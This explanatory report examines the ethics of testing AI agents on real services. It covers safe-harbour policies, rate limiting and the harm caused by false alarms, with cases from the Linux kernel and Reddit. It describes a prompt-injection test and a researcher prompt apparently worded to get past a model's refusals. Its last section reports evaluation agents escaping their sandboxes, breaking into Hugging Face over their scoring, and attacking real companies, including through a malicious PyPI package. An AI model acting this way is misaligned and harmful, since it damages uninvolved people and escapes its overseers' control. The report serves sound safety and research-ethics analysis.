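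It is unclear how many organisations have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do display a badge. The launch announcement names Anthropic, Uber and others as HackerOne customers, but it doesn't name any organisation that had adopted the AI safe harbour.

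CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over testing. OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work, which for some is five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers good-faith research whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability. Like the Justice Department's policy, it does not clearly cover ordinary product testing.

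### Where the AI developer's promise stops

HackerOne's AI safe harbour applies only to AI systems the adopting organisation owns or controls, and adopting it does not widen the scope of a bounty programme. It therefore does not cover testing on third-party systems, where agents mostly operate.

If the developer of the model behind the email assistant adopts the safe harbour, a researcher can plant an instruction in a message and study whether the model obeys it, without worrying that the developer will sue. But if the model obeys and starts sending mail through Gmail, Google has made her no such promise. The developer's support might not protect her much either. GitHub, for instance, offers to make it known that a researcher followed its rules, but expressly declines to defend or indemnify her against third parties.

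The gap is smaller when one company makes the agent and runs the service. Microsoft's rules, for example, could cover both a Microsoft assistant and the Microsoft mailbox it works in. A researcher could plant instructions in her own tenant and test whether the assistant follows them, although the limits on traffic and phishing would still apply.

### Can companies use permission to block research?

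If testers always need the provider's permission, the provider can refuse research that might embarrass it. In *Sandvig*, for example, academics wanted to study whether hiring sites' algorithms discriminate, which the sites were unlikely to welcome. Longpre and colleagues say social media companies used their terms of service to restrict critical research. They add that AI developers have even more control, since researchers generally need an account to use their models and cannot see other people's results. Programmes that give selected researchers access don't fully solve this, because the company chooses who gets in.

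Longpre and colleagues propose keeping some control over access while taking part of the decision away from the company. Developers would let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise research accounts, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. HackerOne's shared standard of good faith has a similar purpose. All of these measures are voluntary, so a company that wants to block research can decline to take part.

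The objection is strongest when the research is about the company whose permission is needed. But the bulk-mail test is about the firm's assistant, and Gmail is only where the test happens. If Google refuses to allow a burst of test mail, it isn't hiding a flaw in Gmail, and the firm can still study its assistant elsewhere.

A shop that objects to outside shopping agents, as Amazon does, could use its rules to prevent independent tests of how those agents behave on its site. An outside body with the power to approve such tests would help, particularly for tests that involve only a few page visits from accounts the tester owns. The body could not consent on behalf of strangers who might receive an agent's messages, so it would have to reject tests that put them at risk or require the tester to ask for their consent first.

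## How do rate limits and abuse detection respond to a test?

A provider's software usually acts on unusual activity before its staff look at it, so a tester who follows every published rule can still trigger the provider's protections. For example, if a planted message makes the firm's assistant send 300 near-identical emails in ten minutes, the provider can respond in up to five steps, though it often stops after the third.

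The provider's response starts with signals, which are facts about the traffic that its servers can record. In this test, they include 300 send requests on one token, the address the requests came from, the recipients and the repeated wording. The provider's software then turns the signals into a count or a score. A rate limit needs only a count, such as the number of messages sent in the past 24 hours. Abuse detection often combines many signals into a score because each is weak evidence on its own. If the count or score crosses a threshold, the software automatically slows or refuses requests, issues a challenge or locks the account. A person may then review the case. The provider also keeps a record, which can count against the account or its internet address next time.

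The reviewer may work for the account holder's organization rather than the provider. SJU's help page *Gmail sending limits in Google Workspace* explains that the university's Google administrators watch for alerts about accounts suspended for excessive mail. They contact the user to verify the activity and may ask for a password reset. If the firm ran its test in a customer's work mailbox, her employer's IT staff could be the first to ask her about it.

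The record can also affect later decisions. OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of an older version of a software security standard, lists recent attempts to unlock an account among the possible grounds for restricting a login. Trying to unlock an account after one lock can therefore make another lock more likely.

### The token bucket

Many services limit requests with a token bucket, which allows short bursts but caps the average rate. The bucket is a number in the service's memory, and its tokens are unrelated to access tokens. It starts at a maximum of B tokens, and the service adds r tokens a second, discarding any that would take it above B. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses any request that arrives when less than one token is left.

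*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, proves a simple limit on what can get through. In any period of t seconds,

requests that pass ≤ B + rt

This holds because the bucket has at most B tokens at the start, gains at most rt more, and loses one for each request that passes.

If a bucket has B = 10 and r = 1 per second, an agent that sends 5 requests a second empties it in 10 / (5 − 1) = 2.5 seconds, because the bucket loses five tokens and gains one every second. After that, one token arrives for every five requests, so the service refuses about 4 in 5. In the first minute, the agent sends 300 requests, of which at most 10 + 60 = 70 pass. An agent that sent one request a second would get all 60 through, so the faster agent gains about ten successful requests and leaves at least 230 errors in the log.

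Token buckets often allow far fewer writes than reads. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API* lists the limits for a service that runs software in the cloud. Requests to look up clusters, which are groups of computing resources, draw on a bucket of 50 tokens that refills at 20 a second. Requests to create or delete clusters draw on a bucket of 20 tokens that refills at one a second.

GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes a similar scheme based on points. Most read requests use one point and most write requests use five, so a cap of 900 points a minute allows 900 reads or 180 writes. GitHub also generally allows no more than 80 content-creating requests a minute and 500 an hour. An agent making 80 a minute would use up its hourly allowance in just over six minutes. Actions on GitHub's website also count towards these two caps, so an agent using a browser has no separate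 allowance.

### Retries and parallel runs

Programs commonly retry a failed request, which is reasonable after a brief network fault but makes rate limiting worse. AWS's software development kit has built-in retries, and AWS's sample error message shows a program stopping after four retries.

If the agent in the example starts five new requests a second and its software immediately retries each refused request up to four times, then on average four of the five requests fail all five attempts, and one succeeds between its first and fifth. The service therefore receives 21 to 25 attempts a second, up from 5 without retries. It still lets only one through, so the agent gets no more work done, while refusals rise from 4 a second to at least 20.

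An AI agent can add a second layer of retries. The model reads the error and calls the tool again, or tries another route to the same result. If it calls the tool three times and the software makes five attempts at each call, one step of the task produces 15 requests. The failed runs in *ClawBench* included many retry loops.

In a plain token bucket, refused requests use no tokens, so the agent can recover as soon as it slows down. But *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft standard for announcing limits, lets each service decide whether unsuccessful requests count against the allowance. If they count, an agent that keeps retrying can keep itself shut out.

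Testers also like to run many copies of an agent at once, because a single run gives little evidence of how often something goes wrong. A run that sends one request a second would be within the limit on its own. Ten such runs on one account with the same bucket send ten requests a second and empty the bucket in about 1.1 seconds, after which the provider refuses 9 in 10 requests. The log of any one run would still show a request rate within the limit.

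Issuing more keys doesn't raise a rate limit. AWS applies these limits to the whole account in each region, and GitHub gives a user 5,000 requests an hour across all her tokens and most of the apps she has authorised. A test in a customer's account can therefore use up the allowance that her other software needs. If parallel runs receive a refusal at the same moment and wait the same time, they also all retry at once, which engineers call a thundering herd. The tester can avoid this by putting every run's requests through one shared queue.

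### The 429 response

Web servers answer each request with a three-digit status code. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines code 429, "Too Many Requests", for clients that exceed a rate limit. The server can add a Retry-After header, a line in the response that gives the wait before a new request. In the paper's example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and sets the wait at 3,600 seconds.

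A 429 response with this header is the provider's instruction to wait. The protocol doesn't force a client to obey it, so the tester has to build the wait into the agent's software.

Services don't all tell a client to wait in the same way. Sending refusals uses resources, so Nottingham and Fielding allow an overloaded server to drop connections instead, which can look like a network fault to the agent. GitHub uses either 429 or 403 for its rate limits, and the sample error from AWS has code 400. Since 403 usually means that access is forbidden and 400 that the request was badly formed, a model that misreads them might look for other credentials or rewrite the request. Gmail shows a person or a browser agent a short error message on the screen. It is safer for ordinary software around the model to recognise all these forms and enforce the wait. The rules of engagement determine whether a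 refusal should end the whole test.

The proposal by Polli and colleagues, still a draft in May 2026, would let services use new headers to tell clients how much of a limit remains, so that clients could slow down before the service refuses a request. The draft warns that a remaining allowance doesn't guarantee that the next request will succeed. It also says the headers are not a form of authorisation, so having 900 messages left for the day doesn't give an account permission to send 900 test messages.

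### What happens to a client that continues

GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API* says a client that has hit a rate limit should obey the Retry-After header if there is one, or wait until the reset time if its hourly allowance has run out. Otherwise, it should wait at least a minute before retrying, wait exponentially longer after each further refusal, and give up after a set number of attempts. GitHub warns that it may ban an app or program that keeps making requests while rate limited.

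A careful tester can still hit a limit on GitHub without warning. A client can check its hourly allowance, but GitHub also enforces secondary limits that the client cannot check. GitHub may change these limits without notice or apply them for undisclosed reasons. This frustrates honest developers, but a full list would help attackers stay just below each threshold.

Gmail's limits matter more for the email assistant. Google lets a paid Workspace user send up to 2,000 messages a day and reach up to 3,000 external recipients. These limits apply over a rolling 24 hours, so they don't reset at midnight. Mail from aliases, delegates and automatic vacation replies also counts towards them. A user who reaches a limit can't send new messages for up to 24 hours but can still receive mail and use other Google services. Google may also suspend the account, and may permanently restrict accounts that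 send spam.

A free trial account can send only 500 messages a day. If the firm opens one for its test, the assistant's burst will reach the limit much earlier than it would in a customer's paid account. Google raises the limits only after the firm has paid at least $100, and the increase can take up to 75 days after that.

If the firm keeps the mail inside its own mailboxes, Google's receiving limits also matter. A Workspace mailbox can receive 60 messages a minute, and Google typically restricts new mail for about 24 hours once an account reaches a receiving limit. Sending 100 messages in a minute to one test mailbox would stay well below the daily sending limit but exceed the per-minute receiving limit. The test might then stop partway for a reason unrelated to the assistant. If the firm counted only the messages that arrived, it could also wrongly conclude that the assistant had limited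 its own sending.

### Failed logins and identity challenges

Providers count failed logins separately because somebody who tries many passwords may be guessing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B, 2025) set requirements for US government services, and other organisations often use them as a benchmark. The section *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account with one authenticator, meaning something that proves the user's identity, such as a password or a code generator. After that, the service must disable the authenticator until the user links it to the account again.

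NIST chose 100 as a compromise between security and the trouble of recovering an account. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Services may set lower limits, and some do. In *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous user asked ARIN, which manages internet addresses, to stop locking accounts after five failed attempts.

A test agent with an outdated password could reach either limit quickly. Twenty parallel runs that each try the password five times add up to 100 failures, even though no single run does anything unusual. Under the NIST guidelines, a successful login should clear the earlier failures, but none of these runs would log in successfully.

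CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* reproduces a NIST requirement that lets an organisation lock an account for a fixed time, lock it until an administrator releases it, or delay the next login attempt. Most automatic locks are temporary, because otherwise anyone who knew a username could permanently shut out its owner by typing wrong passwords.

An identity challenge requires more proof before a login can proceed, such as a code from the account holder's phone. A related check, the CAPTCHA, requires the user to solve a puzzle meant to be hard for software. OWASP lists an unusual location and a first login from a device among the reasons to restrict access. An agent on a newly rented server may meet both conditions even when its password is correct.

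The account holder can usually clear a challenge in a few minutes if she has her phone and knows about the test. But an agent that keeps trying to log in could trigger a stream of approval requests that she could not easily tell from an attack. Some attackers send a person so many requests that she accepts one to make them stop, which NIST calls "authentication fatigue".

### Reputation, suspension and recovery

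Mail services also typically score a sender's reputation, using the domain (the part of the email address after the @ sign) and the internet address of the server that sent the mail. Spam complaints and mail to non-existent addresses tend to lower the scores. A run like AI Village's, which sent mail to invented charity addresses, would score poorly even if the messages were polite. When the score is low, even ordinary mail from the same domain may go to spam folders.

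A damaged sender reputation is harder to reverse than a rate limit because many companies score senders separately. If the firm sends test mail from its business domain, Google could lift a block on the account without changing how other mail services treat the firm's mail.

| Response | Who can reverse it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Refused API request | Nobody needs to; the client waits | Seconds to about an hour, depending on the limit |
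| Gmail block on sending or receiving | Nobody needs to; it ends automatically | Usually within about 24 hours |
| Identity challenge | Account holder | Minutes, if she has the right device |
| Temporary login lock | Nobody needs to; it ends automatically | After a time the provider sets |
| Disabled password or code generator | Account holder, through the provider's recovery process | As long as recovery takes |
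| Suspended Gmail account | Workspace administrator, in some cases | No fixed time |
| Banned GitHub integration | GitHub | No fixed time |
| Damaged sender reputation | Nobody directly; the sender has to build it up again | Gradually |
| Permanent restriction on sending from Gmail | Google, if anyone | Possibly never |

The tester can reverse very little of this, except in accounts she owns. She can stop the agent, but then she has to wait or ask the account holder, an administrator or the provider to act.

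### Why a test looks like an attack

Tests resemble attacks largely because of good experimental practice. Testers script many runs of the same task because one result could be luck, and fifty similar sessions in a row look automated to a provider. Agents can also work faster than people and for longer without a break.

The firm's own precautions make the test look more like spam. If it opens new accounts for the test, it acts like spammers, who keep having to replace accounts they lose. If it writes only to its own mailboxes, the provider sees a small cluster of new accounts sending near-identical messages almost entirely to each other. Splitting the runs between more accounts would reduce the load on each, but it would look like, and might well be, an attempt to get around the limits.

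The planted message is the most suspicious part of the test because it is a real attack and may contain the same text a criminal would use. A provider's filter could reasonably remove it before the assistant reads it. The firm would then learn about the filter but not whether the assistant obeys such messages.

Abuse detection has no access to the tester's intent. The provider's software receives requests, addresses, times and message contents, but not the test plan. The draft by Polli and colleagues includes a single standard error for request patterns that suggest "unintentional or malicious behaviour". A service can detect an abnormal pattern without knowing whether it is unintentional or malicious.

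The firm could add a line to each message saying it is a test, but a spammer could copy the line. Even if providers knew that some bursts came from honest testers, they would have little reason to let an unexplained one through. If one burst in 1,000 were a test, a provider that stopped them all would interrupt one test and 999 real attacks. The tester can give the provider a reason to allow the burst only by arranging the test with it beforehand.

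In the bulk-mail test, the alarm would also be correct in an important sense. If the assistant obeys the planted message, outside text controls what the account sends, which is the kind of event abuse detection is supposed to catch. The firm knows its own staff wrote the text, but the provider has to treat the account as compromised.

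## Why is setting off a provider's protections a separate harm?

If the firm runs its bulk-mail test entirely between its own mailboxes, it is not obvious that anyone could complain about a false alarm.

The argument is roughly that people have grounds to complain when a test sets off a provider's protections, because they often lose time, access or trust, and most of them never agreed to the test. The tester therefore needs a justification for those losses as well as a right to use the account. A small loss can still be justified, and the argument doesn't apply when nobody is noticeably affected, such as when a server automatically refuses a single request.

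### Two wrongs that can occur separately

Suppose the firm's new account sends 300 near-identical messages to the firm's own mailboxes. The provider suspends the account, and a fraud investigator spends an afternoon working out who controls it before she finds that nobody stole anything. The firm invaded no one's privacy, because it used only its own account and data. But the test wasted the investigator's time and delayed help for a customer whose mailbox a criminal had taken over.

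Suppose another company asks its agent to find a document in a shared drive. The agent comes across a folder that a stranger has left open by mistake, and reads her tax records. Because it reads at the pace of an ordinary user, it sets off no alarm and takes up no investigator's time. The company has still wronged the stranger, who may never find out.

Each harm occurs here without the other. A tester will overlook the investigator's lost afternoon if she checks only that she has access to an account, and will overlook the exposure of the stranger's tax records if she watches only for alarms.

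A tester needs more than the account holder's permission, because other people bear most of the consequences of an alarm and she has no right to waive their complaints. These examples alone don't prove this, since her consent would be enough if she could waive every complaint.

### Who pays for an alarm

| Who pays | What it costs them | Who can agree to it |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Lost access, missed messages, the work of recovering the account | The account holder, if she knows the risk |
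| Customers who share an address, domain or quota with the test | Refused requests, mail that lands in spam folders | Each of those customers |
| The provider's staff | Hours of investigation | The provider, as their employer |
| Volunteers who run or moderate a project | Unpaid hours, morale | Each volunteer |
| The provider's detector, and the customers who rely on it | Misleading records, worse thresholds | The provider, for its own data and systems |
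| Later researchers | Stricter rules, less trust | Nobody |

An account holder's consent fully covers only the top row. Even there, she has to know that the provider may lock her out for a day or longer, and she can't consent for the people waiting for her reply. Many offices and universities also put hundreds of people behind one internet address, so blocking that address blocks all of them.

A test can also do less obvious harm to the provider's abuse detection, which often learns from past cases. Staff label an account as abusive or harmless, and the software adjusts its scores to match. Neither label suits the bulk-mail test. If staff mark it as abuse, the software may learn to flag new business accounts that write mostly to each other, as those of a small start-up might, but if they mark it as harmless, the software may learn to let through the kind of burst that a hijacked mailbox produces.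 One test would hardly affect a large provider's scores, but fifty parallel runs might affect a small provider's.

Lost staff time is probably the easiest of these harms to measure. The hours Facebook's staff spent dealing with Power Ventures cost enough to pass the $5,000 threshold in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two university projects show in more detail what happens when researchers test other people's defences without asking, although neither measured the harm from lock-outs or a distorted detector.

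### The Minnesota patches

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone can propose a change to it, called a patch, by emailing the developers, and a maintainer reviews the patch before accepting it. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to see whether the maintainers would catch the flaws.

The fullest account is a report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers. Lu (2021) reprinted it in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, with a reply from the Minnesota team. The researchers sent five patches under two invented names, one of them "James Bond". One patch was apparently an honest fix that went out under a false name because of a setting on a researcher's computer. Another was meant to be faulty but was correct because the researchers had misunderstood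 the code, and a maintainer accepted it. Reviewers rejected the other three. The board concluded that the review process had "worked as intended".

If the matter had ended there, the harm would have been limited to a few reviewers' wasted time. Even that caused resentment. One maintainer had tried to teach what looked like a beginner how to correct a patch that the sender already knew was bad. The board called reviewers' time the scarcest resource in the community and said wasting it this way was especially hurtful.

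The greater harm came after the researchers published their paper. In April 2021, members of the group sent another batch of patches, which were poor. The Minnesota team says these were honest attempts at fixes from a later project, but the kernel developers could not easily tell. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university and to review again all those it had already accepted. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he proposed removing 190 changes immediately and set aside 68 more for manual review.

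The developers re-reviewed 435 changes in total, some of them from before the research group existed:

| Result of the re-review | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed by later changes | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| From before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

More than 80 developers took part, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The board's summary lists the number of changes but not the hours spent. If each change took only 15 minutes, which is a guess, the work took about 109 hours.

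Three bad patches that never got into the kernel led to the re-review of 435 changes. This comparison slightly exaggerates the harm, because the re-review also found 39 faulty changes that needed fixing, and because the poor patches of April 2021 triggered it. But reviewers would probably have rejected those patches as usual if the group had not used false names the year before. Reviewers spent much more effort working out what else they could no longer trust than the little they had spent on the three flawed patches.

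The researchers withdrew their paper on 26 April 2021. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota apologised for the extra work that its "inappropriately designed" project had caused. The halt on patches had applied to the whole university, including people who had nothing to do with the project. The board advised the university to find an experienced developer to check future patches before submitting them.

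The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* allow researchers to study public code and messages freely, but require explicit agreement from each developer whose behaviour they want to study through active experiments. LWN concluded that researchers should not treat a free-software community as a free way to validate an experimental tool. That lesson applies directly to AI agents that write code.

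### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to comments that shift their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025 (dates from Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to join these arguments without telling anyone. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

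The researchers had a public-interest motive. The extended abstract of *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes expert warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. Their methods were much harder to defend. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that some comments came from invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A second AI model guessed posters' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The researchers' prompt falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent. They may have included that line to keep the model from refusing, and if so, they were getting around the model developer's protections as well as Reddit's.

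Ho (2025) reports that Reddit's defences caught 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks. Reddit shadow-banned these accounts, which means it hid their posts without notifying the account holders, while the other 13 carried on. The researchers wrote in their draft that users "never raised concerns" that the comments might come from AI, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

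The same project therefore shows both wrongs. The 21 banned accounts set off Reddit's protections, regardless of what their comments said. But some of the worst deception in the study, including the comments by the supposed rape survivor and the supposed Black man, came from accounts that no protection had stopped and that were still active when the moderators published a list of them.

In March 2025, the researchers told the forum's moderators what they had done. They apologised for breaking the rule against undisclosed AI comments, but said that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The moderators wrote in their announcement to the forum, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that they would have refused permission if asked. They filed an ethics complaint, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The university initially defended publication, arguing that the study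 had yielded important insights and the risks were minimal.

Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company had banned all the accounts, would make formal legal demands, and would strengthen its detection of inauthentic content. The researchers decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to comply fully with the platform's rules. After the backlash, the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. These measures also affect researchers who had no part in the study.

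The forum's loss is harder to measure. People went there to argue with other people, and they now have reason to doubt that they are. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical but defended experiments on online platforms that are transparent and serve the public. They seem to worry that a bad study could discredit good ones.

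### What research ethics requires

Research ethics has long dealt with people who agree to take part in a study, but computer research also affects people who never take part. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) extended the older principles to cover them. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work. The report is guidance, not law, but it is written for company researchers as well as academics, so its intended audience includes the firm with the email assistant.

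*The Menlo Report* sets out four principles, and each bears on the bulk-mail test:

- **Respect for persons.** Researchers should respect people whom a study affects even if they are not its subjects. One member's consent does not imply consent from the rest of a group, so a customer who lends the firm her work mailbox cannot agree on behalf of colleagues who share its domain.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers should identify likely harms and benefits for everyone involved, reduce the harms, and plan for what they will do if something goes wrong. The firm would have to count the provider's investigators among the people it might harm.
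- **Justice.** Researchers should share burdens fairly and not choose a target because it is convenient. An open-source project is very convenient, since anyone can email its developers, but they are often the people least able to spare the time.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers should check the laws and contracts that apply, including those on bulk email and acceptable use, and be open about their methods and accountable for the results. A researcher who uses a false name avoids accountability at the moment when somebody might want to hold her to account.

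*The Menlo Report* recognises that a researcher often can't reach everyone she might affect, and that a provider may sometimes be able to consent for its customers. It warns that requiring every party's agreement could make useful research impossible, but it also calls risky work undesirable if those parties don't at least know about it.

The rules for the 2026 security conference run by USENIX, an association of computing researchers and professionals, require researchers to analyse an experiment's possible effects before they run it on a live service without informed consent. The analysis has to cover effects on the provider, including computing costs, "human effort" and corrupted system state, and on the provider's other users. Researchers should reduce even small risks, even if that means running a smaller experiment or using a harder method. They can't justify an experiment only by pointing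 to an earlier study that did the same thing.

Under these rules, an afternoon that an investigator spends on the alarm counts as a harm even if the researcher owned every account in the study. The rules also call it plainly unethical to foresee that an activity might do harm, do it anyway, and then write about how to avoid the harm next time. The firm already knows that a successful test would produce a burst of spam, so it couldn't present the alarm afterwards as a lesson learned.

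Approval from an ethics board doesn't settle the question under the USENIX rules, because such boards may know little about computer security. For example, the Minnesota board appears to have exempted the patch study from review, and the Zurich researchers had an approval number. But the rules apply only to people who want to publish at the conference, so a company that tests its product and keeps the results to itself can ignore them.

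### Objections and replies

Providers build protections expecting people to trigger them, so triggering one isn't always a separate harm. A rate limit, for example, is meant to absorb honest overuse, and a program that receives a 429 response and waits has used the service more or less as its designers intended. Human review is different because it depends on what the reviewers have agreed to. The Linux kernel community explains that developers who accept patches by email have agreed to receive contributions made in good faith, many of which will be bad, but not patches that somebody made bad on purpose. Similarly, a provider's fraud team expects false alarms from confused customers but hasn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

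Others say that one test is negligible beside the attacks a provider faces every day. The Zurich researchers made a version of this argument. Ho reports that they called their 10 to 15 posts a day negligible next to the forum's 7,000, and those posts were only about 0.2% of the traffic. *The Menlo Report* gives the argument some support, because it tells review boards to weigh a study's risks against what people already experience in ordinary use. A test that produces a few refused requests adds no more to a provider's burden than a badly written calendar app does.

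But a test can burden a provider even if it adds little to the provider's total traffic. The Minnesota patches were a tiny fraction of the kernel's mail, yet they contributed to a re-review by more than 80 people. The burden also depends on the provider's size. Suppose the staff of a small provider review 20 alerts a week, of which 10 are real attacks. If a test adds 50 alerts, the share of real attacks falls from 50% to about 14%. The staff then have to work longer hours, or raise the alert threshold and miss some attacks. The fact that providers already face attacks every day is a poor reason to give the staff who handle them more work.

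A stronger objection is that testing defences serves the public. If reviewers had missed the flawed kernel patches, for example, Linux users would have had good reason to want to know. Some of this research is worth the harm it causes, and a provider with something to hide will rarely volunteer for it. However, the researchers usually decide for themselves that the benefits are large enough, and the harm falls on other people. Both projects also lost much of their expected benefit, because one team withdrew its paper and the other chose not to publish. In any case, the firm with the email assistant can't make this argument, because it isn't testing Google's defences.

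The last objection is that asking first spoils realism. It does, but that doesn't justify an exception. Reviewers who expect flawed patches will read more carefully, and forum users who know about AI accounts will argue differently. The Zurich team was right that disclosure would have changed its study, and the moderators would have stopped it altogether. But under the US rules that *The Menlo Report* follows, an ethics board can waive consent only if a study meets four conditions: the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the study is impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers tell the subjects more afterwards where appropriate. Lost realism helps to meet only the third. The moderators' refusal would also have been a valid answer to whether the forum wanted to bear the study's burdens.

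The objection that advance notice makes a test unrealistic is usually weaker when the test is of an AI agent. The firm wants to see how its assistant responds to a planted message, and the assistant receives the same input whether or not Google knows about the test. Notice would spoil the result only if Google then treated the account differently, or if the firm wanted to learn how Google's staff respond to a surprise. In the second case the firm would be studying Google's staff, so it would need Google's permission anyway. Google could still keep the exercise realistic by telling a manager but not the investigators.

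### Why disguise is no remedy

Keeping a test inconspicuous so that no alarm goes off would make several other things worse, even if it worked and saved someone a few hours of investigation.

A provider's protections are often its only way to object to a test that nobody told it about. A tester who disguises her traffic takes away that chance and deceives the provider, without reducing the load on the servers or any effect on bystanders. If the provider later finds out, it has to wonder what else it missed, as the kernel developers did when they learned about the false names. Those names had kept the reviewers from recognising an experiment, and they made every later contribution from the university look suspicious.

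The Zurich study shows that accounts can do harm without setting off a provider's protections. The 13 accounts that Reddit had not removed went on deceiving people. A tester who keeps only the runs that avoid detection may be choosing the runs in which nobody can stop her.

Keeping within a published limit also prevents alarms, but it differs from evading them because the provider has announced how much use it will accept, and the tester uses no more than that under her own name. A tester can check a method by asking whether it would still work if the provider knew about it. Sending fewer messages would still work, but pretending to be several unrelated customers wouldn't, and neither would finding an unpublished threshold by trial and error and staying just below it. Splitting a test across several accounts also fails this check, even if each account stays within its limit, because the provider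 meant the limit to cap what one customer can do.

Sending even ten phishing emails breaks the rules, but the firm can use a published limit to make its bulk-mail test much smaller. If the firm's software stopped every run after 10 messages, 40 runs would send at most 400, which is within a trial account's daily limit, and the firm would still learn whether the assistant had started to obey the planted instruction. It would have to space out the runs to stay within the limit on incoming mail. It should also tell Google beforehand, because a spam filter could reasonably flag even the first ten messages.

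## What happened when test agents reached real services?

Testers can warn a provider about a test only if they know the agent will reach it. In several tests that came to light in 2026, the testers either thought their agents couldn't reach outside services or didn't foresee what the agents would do with that access. The agents broke into companies, published malicious software and tried to trick the maintainers of an open-source project, and none of the people affected had agreed to a test.

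All of these were cybersecurity tests, and most were capture-the-flag exercises. In these, the tester hides secret information, called the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. Testers want to find out how dangerous a model could be if misused, so they usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests in the developer's public products. Because the agent has been told to attack, the danger is that it attacks a system outside the simulated network.

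### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible for a break-in between 11 and 13 July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They got into its production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found the likely connection to its agents four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026).

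OpenAI had authorised a cybersecurity test inside an isolated environment. The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, as Anthropic recounts in its own July disclosure. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other, but that failed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

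People first assumed that the agents wanted to cheat, and Willison (2026) wrote in July that they had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to their own test. METR later concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring software worked, not to steal the answers. On either account, the agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, because they thought it had something to do with their score.

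### Four incidents at one testing partner

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which led Anthropic to check its own records. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reported a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious.

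The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, had set up the environments for all seven. Anthropic had authorised attacks on fictional companies there. It told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where the models could look for the flag.

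| Model | Why it left its intended target | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | An outsider's machine, with administrator access and one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name | The company's live application and user records | In the worst run, the company's server stopped responding |
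| Claude Mythos 5 | It decided to reach the fictional company through a public software registry | 15 real systems and a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | One company's online application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The Mythos 5 run reached the most systems. The model had found a document suggesting that someone at the fictional company would install a particular package from PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. It decided to publish a malicious package for that person to install. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it thought it needed. After it published the package, 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies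 that routinely check new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour.

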